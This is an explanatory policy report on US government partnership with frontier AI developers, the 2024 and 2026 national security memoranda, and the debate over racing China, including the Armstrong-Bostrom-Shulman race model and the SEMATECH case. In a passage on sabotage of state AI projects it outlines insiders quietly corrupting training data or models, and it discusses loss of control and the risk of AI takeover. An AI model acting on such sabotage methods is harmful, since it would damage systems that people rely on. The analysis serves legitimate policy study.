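# Government partnership with companies, universities and civil society in frontier AI, and the argument about losing ground to competitors

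## Background: who builds frontier AI and what governments want from it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Private companies build these systems on computers they own or rent. Governments want to use the systems for defence and intelligence, and to know that they are safe. Government partnership means the arrangements through which governments pursue both aims with companies, universities and civil society (charities, advocacy groups and other non-profits outside the state). US officials usually justify partnership by arguing that a government that tries to do without outside AI developers will fall behind rival states, above all China.

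### Training a model and running it

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually shortened to NSM-25, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public tests or similar assessments. AI performance has since improved, so a model that met this definition in 2024 would not meet it now. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, contrasts these general-purpose models with the AI that security officials had dealt with from 2012 to 2022, such as face and voice recognition, where each system did roughly one job.

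Developers build such a model by training a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. Post-training then makes this broad but raw model usable. People rate its answers, or software checks its solutions to problems in mathematics and code, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

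Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, differs from training in that the weights no longer change. The chips run a user's question through the network to produce an answer. One answer takes very little computing power compared with a training run, but a heavily used model has to produce enormous numbers of them, and newer "reasoning" models need more for each because they work through intermediate steps first. Specialised computing power, or compute, therefore still matters after a model has been trained. An intelligence agency given the weights of the world's best model would still need racks of chips, in a building secure enough for secret material, before its analysts could use it.

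Frontier AI is expensive to build, and the cost is rising fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a frontier training run costs $100 million, one two years later would cost about $1.2 billion. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

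Training and running models both make up a substantial part of a developer's spending. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and other research in 2025, and $2.7 billion on running models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows that most R&D compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went to something other than the final training runs of released models. A budget for a rival model based only on the cost of the final run will therefore be too low.

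Few organisations can sustain this spending. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Epoch AI chose five leading developers for its estimates of who uses the world's AI chips: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Each is an American company or part of one, and none belongs to a government. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (with Horowitz) that American security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own, and that the country is among the largest customers for a technology its government did not design and cannot replicate. "Cannot" is debatable, since a rich state could in principle pay for its own models, but as a description of 2026 the claim fits the spending figures.

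### What the agencies would do with it

Intelligence analysis is the clearest case, because analysts collect far more material than they can read. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis also described plans to put AI "coworkers" into the software analysts use. They would help with basic tasks while humans stay involved, and CIA staff would eventually run teams of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Two months later, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's own journal, warned that machine-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

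In cyber defence, governments can use models that read and write code to search their own software for flaws before an intruder finds them. The same skill is equally useful to attackers. In NSM-25, the White House told the National Security Agency to test models for their capacity both to detect cyber threats and to generate them. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, a defender with early access to a closed model has about half a year before the same level of skill is available to everyone.

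OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*, a trade press analysis, lists planning and logistics alongside intelligence and cyber defence. A staff officer moving a unit overseas has to get ships, fuel, spare parts and medical supplies to arrive in a workable order, using records from databases that do not match, and has to redo the whole plan when a port closes. A general-purpose model can draft such a plan and redraft it in minutes, though somebody still has to check the result. The same model could also serve intelligence analysts and network defenders, and in NSM-25 the White House expected such shared systems to replace many single-purpose tools.

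### The warning of October 2024

President Biden issued NSM-25 on 24 October 2024. Its opening section recalls that in earlier technological shifts, American security institutions pioneered the technology themselves, including radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. Paragraph 1(d) says the latest shift in AI, by contrast, "has occurred mostly outside of Government" and relies on computing power and expertise held largely by the private sector. Paragraph 1(e) adds that although nobody can predict technology with certainty, the forces behind recent progress (better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's willingness to invest and larger training data sets) showed little sign of weakening. The argument depends on this forecast because if progress were about to stall, a government could wait and buy the mature product later.

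The White House concluded in paragraph 1(f) that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it acts "with responsible speed and in partnership with industry, civil society, and academia".

The White House tied the warning to two aims: using AI for the national security mission, and ensuring the safety, security and trustworthiness of American AI "writ large", including commercial models that no agency will ever buy. For the first aim, the government needs outsiders to supply models, chips and engineers. The second requires access to models before their release and researchers who know how to test them. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, connected the two aims in the speech that launched the memorandum. According to CSIS, he feared that the United States could have the best team and still lose by leaving it off the field. He also held that work on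 safety would speed up adoption, since officials are slow to use a tool they distrust.

The wording is slightly inconsistent about who loses ground. In the warning it is the government, but in the next sentence it is the United States that risks losing its technological edge. American companies could keep that edge even if the Pentagon lagged well behind them. How far the warning holds depends partly on which one a speaker means.

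### The replacement of June 2026

NSM-25 is no longer in force. President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which organises policy under four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must clear away unnecessary barriers and maintain "deep, proactive partnerships with industry", so that their staff get the most advanced frontier models without delay.
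- Adaptation: agencies take commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and fit it to their missions, and may customise or build systems themselves where a commercial product will not do.
- Assurance: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company or adversary may have the power to disable or materially alter them without the government's knowledge and approval.
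- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

In its *Fact Sheet* on the change, the White House blamed NSM-25 for burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and leaving the armed forces dependent on single vendors. Outside readers disagree about how much has changed. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who assessed the text with Nguyen, sees more continuity than change apart from the rhetoric. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a decisive turn from putting governance first to putting speed first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service.

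Horowitz is more convincing on the reasoning about rivals, which barely changed under the new president. The Trump White House also complains that bureaucracy slowed American agencies while competitors kept deploying AI. The critics have a stronger case on the checks. NSM-25 assigned voluntary pre-release testing of new models to a civilian standards body, while the new memorandum concentrates on testing the systems that agencies themselves use. The new memorandum also sets stricter rules for suppliers and no longer lists civil society as a partner.

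### The agencies

NSPM-11 applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role, which the White House collectively calls the "national security enterprise".

- The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, runs the armed forces and puts commercial models on its classified networks.
- The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the 18 members of the intelligence community, among them the CIA, which gathers and analyses foreign intelligence.
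- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and its AI Security Center works with companies on the security of their models.
- The Department of Energy owns the national laboratories and, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, tests whether models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.
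- The Department of Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and which NSM-25 made the main point of contact for AI developers.
- The Department of Homeland Security helps to defend power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
- The National Science Foundation pays for university research and shares computing power with academics.

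President Trump did not address NSPM-11 to Commerce or to the National Science Foundation, although NSM-25 had given work to both.

### What counts as partnership

Officials use the word "partnership" loosely, and the White House left it out of the definitions in NSPM-11. In this report it means an arrangement in which a government and an outside body each contribute resources or knowledge to a shared aim, beyond the purchase of a finished product. For example, NSPM-11 orders the Department of War, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with willing companies against the theft of advanced AI, including "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The two sides can do this better together than alone because the agencies can offer intelligence about threats and help with vetting staff, while the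 companies know their own systems. The companies have to open those systems up to some degree for joint exercises, in which the two sides attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Buying is simpler than partnership because the government just pays and the supplier delivers. For example, NSPM-11 directs agencies to update their procurement so that they can quickly adopt new models from several vendors. In practice, buying and partnership overlap. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. Such an agreement is a sale if the company only activates an account, but it becomes a partnership if the company's engineers then work alongside military staff to adapt the system to a mission, because both sides are contributing.

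When a government regulates, companies must comply whether or not they share its aims. In October 2022, for example, the Biden administration restricted American chip firms' exports to China of the semiconductor technology behind advanced AI. The line between regulation and voluntary cooperation is not always clear. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 as a voluntary regulatory regime.

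In arm's-length funding, the government provides money or equipment and lets the recipient choose the work. Under NSM-25, the National Science Foundation was to use a pilot of the National AI Research Resource to distribute computing power and data to universities, non-profits and independent researchers who would otherwise lack them. The stated purpose was to keep American research competitive, and the researchers did not have to join any agency's project.

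Under nationalisation, the state takes ownership or full control of a company or its assets, so there is no longer an outside partner. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of the American railways for the war effort. The federal government ran them until 1920, but shareholders kept their shares and received compensation.

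## The argument that governments lose ground without partnership

The warning in NSM-25 takes up a single sentence, and officials who repeat it seldom spell out the steps between "AI matters" and "the government needs partners". In full, the competitive-loss argument runs:

1. Frontier AI gives a large security advantage to the states that use it.
2. The means to build it lie outside government.
3. Rival states are close behind and will use their own AI.
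4. A government cannot match them alone in time.
5. Partnership with outside developers gains more than it costs.

If all five are true, a government that refuses partnership gives up ground it could have held. Because the argument needs every step, it can be weaker than it sounds when summed up in one sentence. Someone who thought each step 80% likely, independently of the others, should give the whole argument only about a one-in-three chance of being sound. The steps aren't independent, though, and a government may sensibly act on a one-in-three risk if the loss would be bad enough.

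### Three ways to lose ground

Some people who warn about losing ground mean that a rival will own the best model. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who say that democracies must develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

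Others use "losing ground" to mean slower military adoption. In the speech that launched NSM-25, Sullivan told officers at the National Defense University that American agencies had to deploy AI faster than rivals did. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, goes further and argues that the military needs models that are tested, certified and built into working systems, and doesn't need the latest or best ones.

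Slower diffusion of AI is another kind of loss, and it could take decades to show. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, written for the Stimson Center in Washington, Burrows argues that the country that embeds AI across its economy will beat the one with slightly better models.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the fullest case for diffusion in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that when a technology has uses throughout the economy, the number of people who can apply it competently matters more than who invented it. Ding studied three industrial revolutions and found that they fit badly with the common account of rising powers, which credits the country that dominates the newest industries. Before 1914 Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because it had a broad base of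 ordinary mechanical engineers who applied machine tools across many trades. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States, where computing spread more widely.

Three cases are a small sample, and AI might break the pattern, because a capable model can do some of the work that engineers once had to do to apply a new technology. Ding's theory is also about economic growth over a generation, so it is little help in thinking about a crisis a few months away. But under the theory, a country could lose ground even if it had the best model in the world.

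The five premises do different amounts of work depending on which loss a speaker has in mind.

| Premise | Weaker best model | Slower military adoption | Slower diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large advantage | Even a modest lead in the best model has to matter | AI has to make forces and analysts noticeably more effective | AI has to raise productivity across the economy |
| Means outside government | Essential | Essential for models and engineers | Minor, since most users are outside government whoever builds the model |
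| Rivals close | The rival's best model has to be nearly as good | The rival has to field AI quickly, even with worse models | The rival has to spread AI quickly |
| Government cannot do it alone | Essential | Essential unless an older or freely available model would do | Obvious, since no government could do this alone |
| Partnership worth the cost | Essential, with AI developers | Essential, with AI developers and defence suppliers | Essential, but mostly with universities, colleges and ordinary firms |

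The version of the argument about military adoption assumes the least about the future of AI, and it is the one in which the government itself clearly falls behind. The version about having the best model supports partnership less well, because American companies took the lead with little help from the agencies that now want to join them.

### How large the advantage is

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could decide the balance of power. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. A state with what they call subnuclear dominance could subdue its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrent intact, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure all at once. A state with a strategic monopoly could also neutralise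 the deterrent, by finding every missile submarine and mobile launcher or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

Developers would reach such weapons by using AI to do AI research. A developer might run 10,000 copies of a system that works as a world-class researcher at 100 times human pace. Even if bottlenecks held the overall gain to tenfold, the developer would make a decade of progress in a year. A rival that reached the same point a year later would by then be ten years' work behind.

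Many people doubt that any such lead would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's view that states could protect their submarines and launchers with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that Chinese labs have stayed close behind American ones and argues that they would probably follow them to superintelligence, much as the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Contributors to Lawfare, a national security law site, object to describing the competition as a race, on the grounds that military AI has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks as competitors copy and distil each other's work.

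Even a short lead can matter. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and in cyber conflict a few months might be enough to do serious damage. But these examples support a much weaker claim than the forecast of a strategic monopoly, which has no direct evidence.

The warning in NSM-25 does not depend on the monopoly. Sullivan said he asked scientists and executives what to expect next, and their answers ranged from exponential growth within the decade to a plateau. Those who expected a plateau still thought AI was important, and expected most of its value to come from the "last-mile work" of applying existing models. A government that is slow to use AI therefore loses out under either forecast, so agencies have good reason to start practising. This argument does little to justify racing for the best model, because everyone catches up if progress plateaus.

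### Who holds the means

Hardly anybody disputes that private companies have most of the chips and engineers, but people disagree about whether the government has to accept this. Sullivan pointed out that federal agencies paid for a large share of AI research in the twentieth century, before companies took over. He welcomed the change, partly because taxpayers no longer have to cover the full cost of training.

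A critic can answer that AI ended up outside government because of a spending decision, and that a different decision could bring some of it back. In the same speech, Sullivan complained that federal funding for non-defence research had fallen that year, while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10% a year. The White House also told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they build or renovate computing facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a determined government could use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to channel chips into its own project.

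People are harder to requisition than chips. In NSM-25, the White House credited much of the industry's strength to scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who had moved to the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a large fraction of the top researchers in any state project would have to be Chinese nationals, which would make secrecy very difficult. So the government could acquire the means to develop frontier AI over some years, but a president could not order the transfer within a few months.

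### How close rivals are, and what they want

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and Schmidt chaired, made the best-known case about China in its 2021 final report. China's government had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the commissioners thought it had the money and talent to try. They judged the United States unprepared. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, they asked for more federal research funding, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The White House also warned in NSM-25 that competitors "may soon devote resources" to research that American developers could not match without government support.

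Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks Washington has misread China's aims. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of two countries racing to AGI powerful but misleading. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors sets out the evidence in Transformer. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on getting AI into industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has not made a concerted effort to pool the country's compute, as a serious national AGI project would require. Chinese planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. Private investment also supports this view. The Chinese developer Zhipu raised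 about $2 billion from several funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's second complaint is that talk of a race could bring one about. American officials who believe in a race restrict China's access to chips and announce that they are seeking global dominance. Chinese officials who would have been content with factory automation then have to plan for an opponent who says it wants to dominate them, and those who favour safety rules lose the argument at home. Transformer gives a small example: the White House published an AI plan during the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai that opened by describing a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant remarked how hard this made life for people pressing for guardrails in China. Essays collected by the Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, also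 warn that such talk can be self-fulfilling. If they are right, an American government cannot decide what to do just by checking whether China is racing now, because its own actions will affect whether China races later.

The people who spread the story also had a financial interest in it. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website arguing that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. These financial interests are a reason to ask for better evidence, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

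One objection to the rebuttal is that a secret AGI programme might not appear in public plans, though a state would find it hard to hide the chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is outpacing the United States in spreading AI through society, but it objects to commentators who infer that China has lost interest in AGI. The title of Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* suggests that the country is pursuing several goals at once.

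Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence weakens only one version of the competitive-loss argument. If China cares most about putting AI to use, the fear that it will build the best model looks exaggerated, but the fear that it will overtake the United States in adoption looks better founded. Ding argued in 2023 that China was much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them, which eases the second fear somewhat, but CSET's finding, which is about AI specifically, supports it. How far apart the two countries' models are, and how freely the Chinese army can draw on them, are separate questions of measurement.

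### What could go wrong with going it alone

A government that built its own frontier model would have to move as fast as the field. Sullivan thought an AI application might look fundamentally different within six weeks. Agencies that plan in annual budgets would struggle to adapt that quickly.

Another objection, from Hendrycks and colleagues, is that rivals would sabotage a state project. They argue that rivals would notice a crash programme to build superintelligence, since they can see a huge data centre from space and can bribe or hack the people inside. The project might then go wrong in a way that endangers everybody, or succeed and leave the rivals at the mercy of the state that owns it. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so they have good reason to stop the work before it finishes.

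They would also have plenty of ways to do it:

- Spies could read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
- Insiders and hackers could quietly corrupt the training data or the model, so that a long training run produced something mediocre. Training runs often disappoint anyway, which gives a saboteur cover.
- Open cyberattacks could knock out the cooling or the power supply.
- As a last resort, a rival could fire missiles at the data centre.

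Burying the site would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would not protect against insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no great power can count on finishing such a project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers in the Cold War.

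A second commentary from the Lowy Institute disputes the analogy with nuclear deterrence, which it says works because nobody gains by striking first. If the first state to reach AGI wins nearly everything, each side has a reason to race, and even to launch an unsafe system before the other does. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that sabotage is meant to stop either side from winning that race, but each side would have to see the other's progress clearly and act in time, and they offer no evidence that states could do so reliably.

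Another problem is that their argument supports partnership only if the partnership has more modest aims than the state project would have had. The rival is alarmed by the bid for a monopoly, and would be just as alarmed if OpenAI or Google ran the data centre under a government contract. The threat of sabotage is therefore a reason not to rush towards superintelligence, rather than a reason for a government to work with companies.

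A government may not need a frontier model for every task. An agency could run a freely downloadable model on its own machines and accept being some months behind. That may be good enough for sorting documents or planning supply convoys, but probably not for cyber defence, where the attacker may have the newer model. Even running a downloadable model takes engineers who can adapt and test it, and most of them work outside government.

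### What partnership and racing might cost

Through partnership, companies get warnings about spies and hackers, agencies get current models and help in using them, and both learn where the models fail. Sullivan argued that safety work also speeds up adoption, pointing to the early railways, where safety standards gave people the confidence to run trains faster.

The main drawback is that fear of a rival, the reason officials give for partnership, also pushes everyone to hurry. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race. The United States might lose it. Fear of a shift in the balance of power might start a war, particularly if hurried governments hand military decisions to machines. Or the developers might lose control of what they build, in which case it would hardly matter who came first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has already led Washington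 to sacrifice domestic AI regulation.

A government could partner with companies mainly to test models and slow down the dangerous ones, rather than to race. But NSM-25 cited competitors as a reason for both speed and safety, and when the two conflict, an official who has just told Congress that China is about to win will find it hard to ask for a delay. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race for superintelligence might accept a chance of disaster above one in ten.

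### A model of how rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this pressure that is simple enough to work through by hand.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.

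A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In one example, two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the added risk of ruining a victory they would have had anyway outweighs the extra chance of winning from any further cut. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had taken every precaution, and the chance of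 disaster is 50%.

If enmity is instead 0.5, two fully careful teams each expect a payoff of 0.75, because losing to a careful rival is now worth something. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 expects slightly less, about 0.74, so neither team cuts.

In general, for *n* teams who know nothing about anyone's capability, safety settles at μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or at 1 if that figure comes out above 1. With μ = 1 this gives:

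| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Raising μ makes everyone safer, because skill then counts for more than recklessness. With μ = 2, two teams take every precaution even at full enmity.

The surprising result is that disaster becomes more likely when two rival teams can see each other's capabilities. At full enmity, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, and at an enmity of 0.5 it rises from zero to 42%. A leading team that sees a rival just behind it cuts corners to stay in front. This is uncomfortable for intelligence agencies, whose job is to find out how close the other side is.

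Government partnership could raise or lower these numbers. If officials persuade companies to pool their work, there are fewer teams. If they add a national rivalry to a commercial one, enmity goes up, because hostile states might care much more about whose AI works than firms competing for customers do. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and all three are harder across a hostile border than within one country.

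The 50% figure is not a forecast. The model assumes a single prize and a single moment of victory, so its figures don't apply if AI competition has no end point. But anyone who argues for speed on the grounds that the first superintelligence will settle everything has already accepted that assumption, and should also take the loss of safety into account.

### The missile gap

The United States has been wrong about a rival's lead before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence officers expected the Soviets to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production. Air Force officers, whose service would get much of any new money, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. President Eisenhower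 doubted the gap existed, but he could not publish the secret spy-plane photographs that gave him reason to.

In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy-plane flights combined. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The real number was about four, well below the American total. Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians often cite Soviet inferiority as one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, so the American response to a missile gap that didn't exist may have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis.

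Here the premise that rivals were close, or in this case ahead, was false, so the case for haste was wrong too. The episode resembles Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of AI in that a rival boasted, officials could not check its claims, and advocates had budgets at stake. But it also supports partnership. The CIA and the Air Force built the Corona satellite with Lockheed, Kodak and other companies, and it disproved the fear that had been driving policy. A government can benefit from working with outsiders even when it is wrong about its rivals, especially if the work helps it discover the mistake.

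A rival's AI capabilities would be harder to assess than its weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise. But Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to download, whereas the Soviet Union under Khrushchev gave the CIA no such access to its missiles.

### SEMATECH

In the 1980s Japanese chipmakers were ahead of American ones. They took market share so quickly that in 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, described the American industry's decline as a possible threat to national security. That year the government and a group of American chipmakers (14 by 1988) set up SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve how American firms made chips.

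*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how the American chip consortium Sematech worked. The Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year, just under half of a budget of roughly $200 million. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. More than half of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from member firms for between six months and two and a half years. The consortium admitted only American-owned companies and could not sell chips itself. It tested new manufacturing equipment and passed the results to its members. In the early 1990s it moved towards funding American equipment makers, and three members left, complaining that it had drifted from its original purpose.

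American chipmakers recovered over the same years, and some people gave SEMATECH part of the credit. Irwin and Klenow asked a narrower question, whether membership changed what firms spent on research. They had two possibilities in mind:

- If the consortium got firms to commit to research that benefits the whole industry, and which no firm would pay for alone, members should spend more.
- If it let them share research they would otherwise have duplicated, members should spend less.

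The distinction matters for policy because firms already have a strong incentive to save money by sharing and, in Irwin and Klenow's view, need no subsidy to do it.

Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members with non-members in a sample of 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between firms, the firms' ages and industry-wide ups and downs. Membership was associated with a drop in research spending equal to about 1.4% of sales. Members in the sample sold $20.7 billion of goods in 1991, so the drop came to about $300 million a year. Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH had mostly saved its members from duplicating each other's research, but they could not tell whether it had made members more productive.

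They listed three other causes that might explain most of the recovery. The dollar had fallen, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan had weakened foreign competition. The market had also moved from memory chips towards microprocessors.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reanalyzed Irwin and Klenow's data and found serious mistakes. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, and one of their estimates of the effect on research spending was about a hundred times too large. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make or design chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the estimates still varied widely depending on which firms and years they included. As far as they could tell, SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they said this did not settle whether the subsidy was justified. For example, sharing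 the early stages of a project can make the later stages affordable, so the savings may lead to new research elsewhere.

They put most weight on the fact that the consortium's members kept paying after federal funding ended in fiscal year 1996, at levels above their earlier contributions. The companies evidently thought the consortium was worth their money. It is harder to say whether it was worth the public's money, since firms that valued it so highly might have paid for all of it from the start, or might never have got it going without the government paying half.

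Economists cannot say how much the partnership contributed, even though the rival and the loss of ground were real, the budget was clear, and they have had decades of hindsight. The government's $100 million was also small by the standards of frontier AI, where a developer now spends that much on computing in a day or so. It was less than a twentieth of what the members in Irwin and Klenow's sample spent on research in 1991.

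Ding's work also raises doubt about how much was at stake, because it implies that Japan's lead in chips would not have made it the stronger economy anyway. Competitors could also copy the consortium, whatever it did for American firms. According to Flamm and Wang, SEMATECH's founders had partly copied Japan's joint chip projects of the late 1970s, and in the mid-1990s Japanese chipmakers set up a new round of consortia modelled on SEMATECH.

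## How far apart American and Chinese AI are

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models were usually four to eight months behind the best American ones. Other well-known comparisons put the gap at about 3%. Both figures can describe the same models because the testers chose different tasks and units.

### Measuring the gap in months

Testers measure the gap in months by finding the first American model that scored about as well as a new Chinese model, then counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI uses the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

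CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), CAISI judged the model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

CAISI borrowed its scale from a statistical method used for school exams. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of solving the task depends only on the difference between the two scores. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, and an extra 200 multiplies them by about 3.2. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 200 points higher has a 76% chance.

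DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek's model means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times better. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model should succeed about 7% of the time.

Those are averages over very uneven results:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
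|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics for schools | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public code | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
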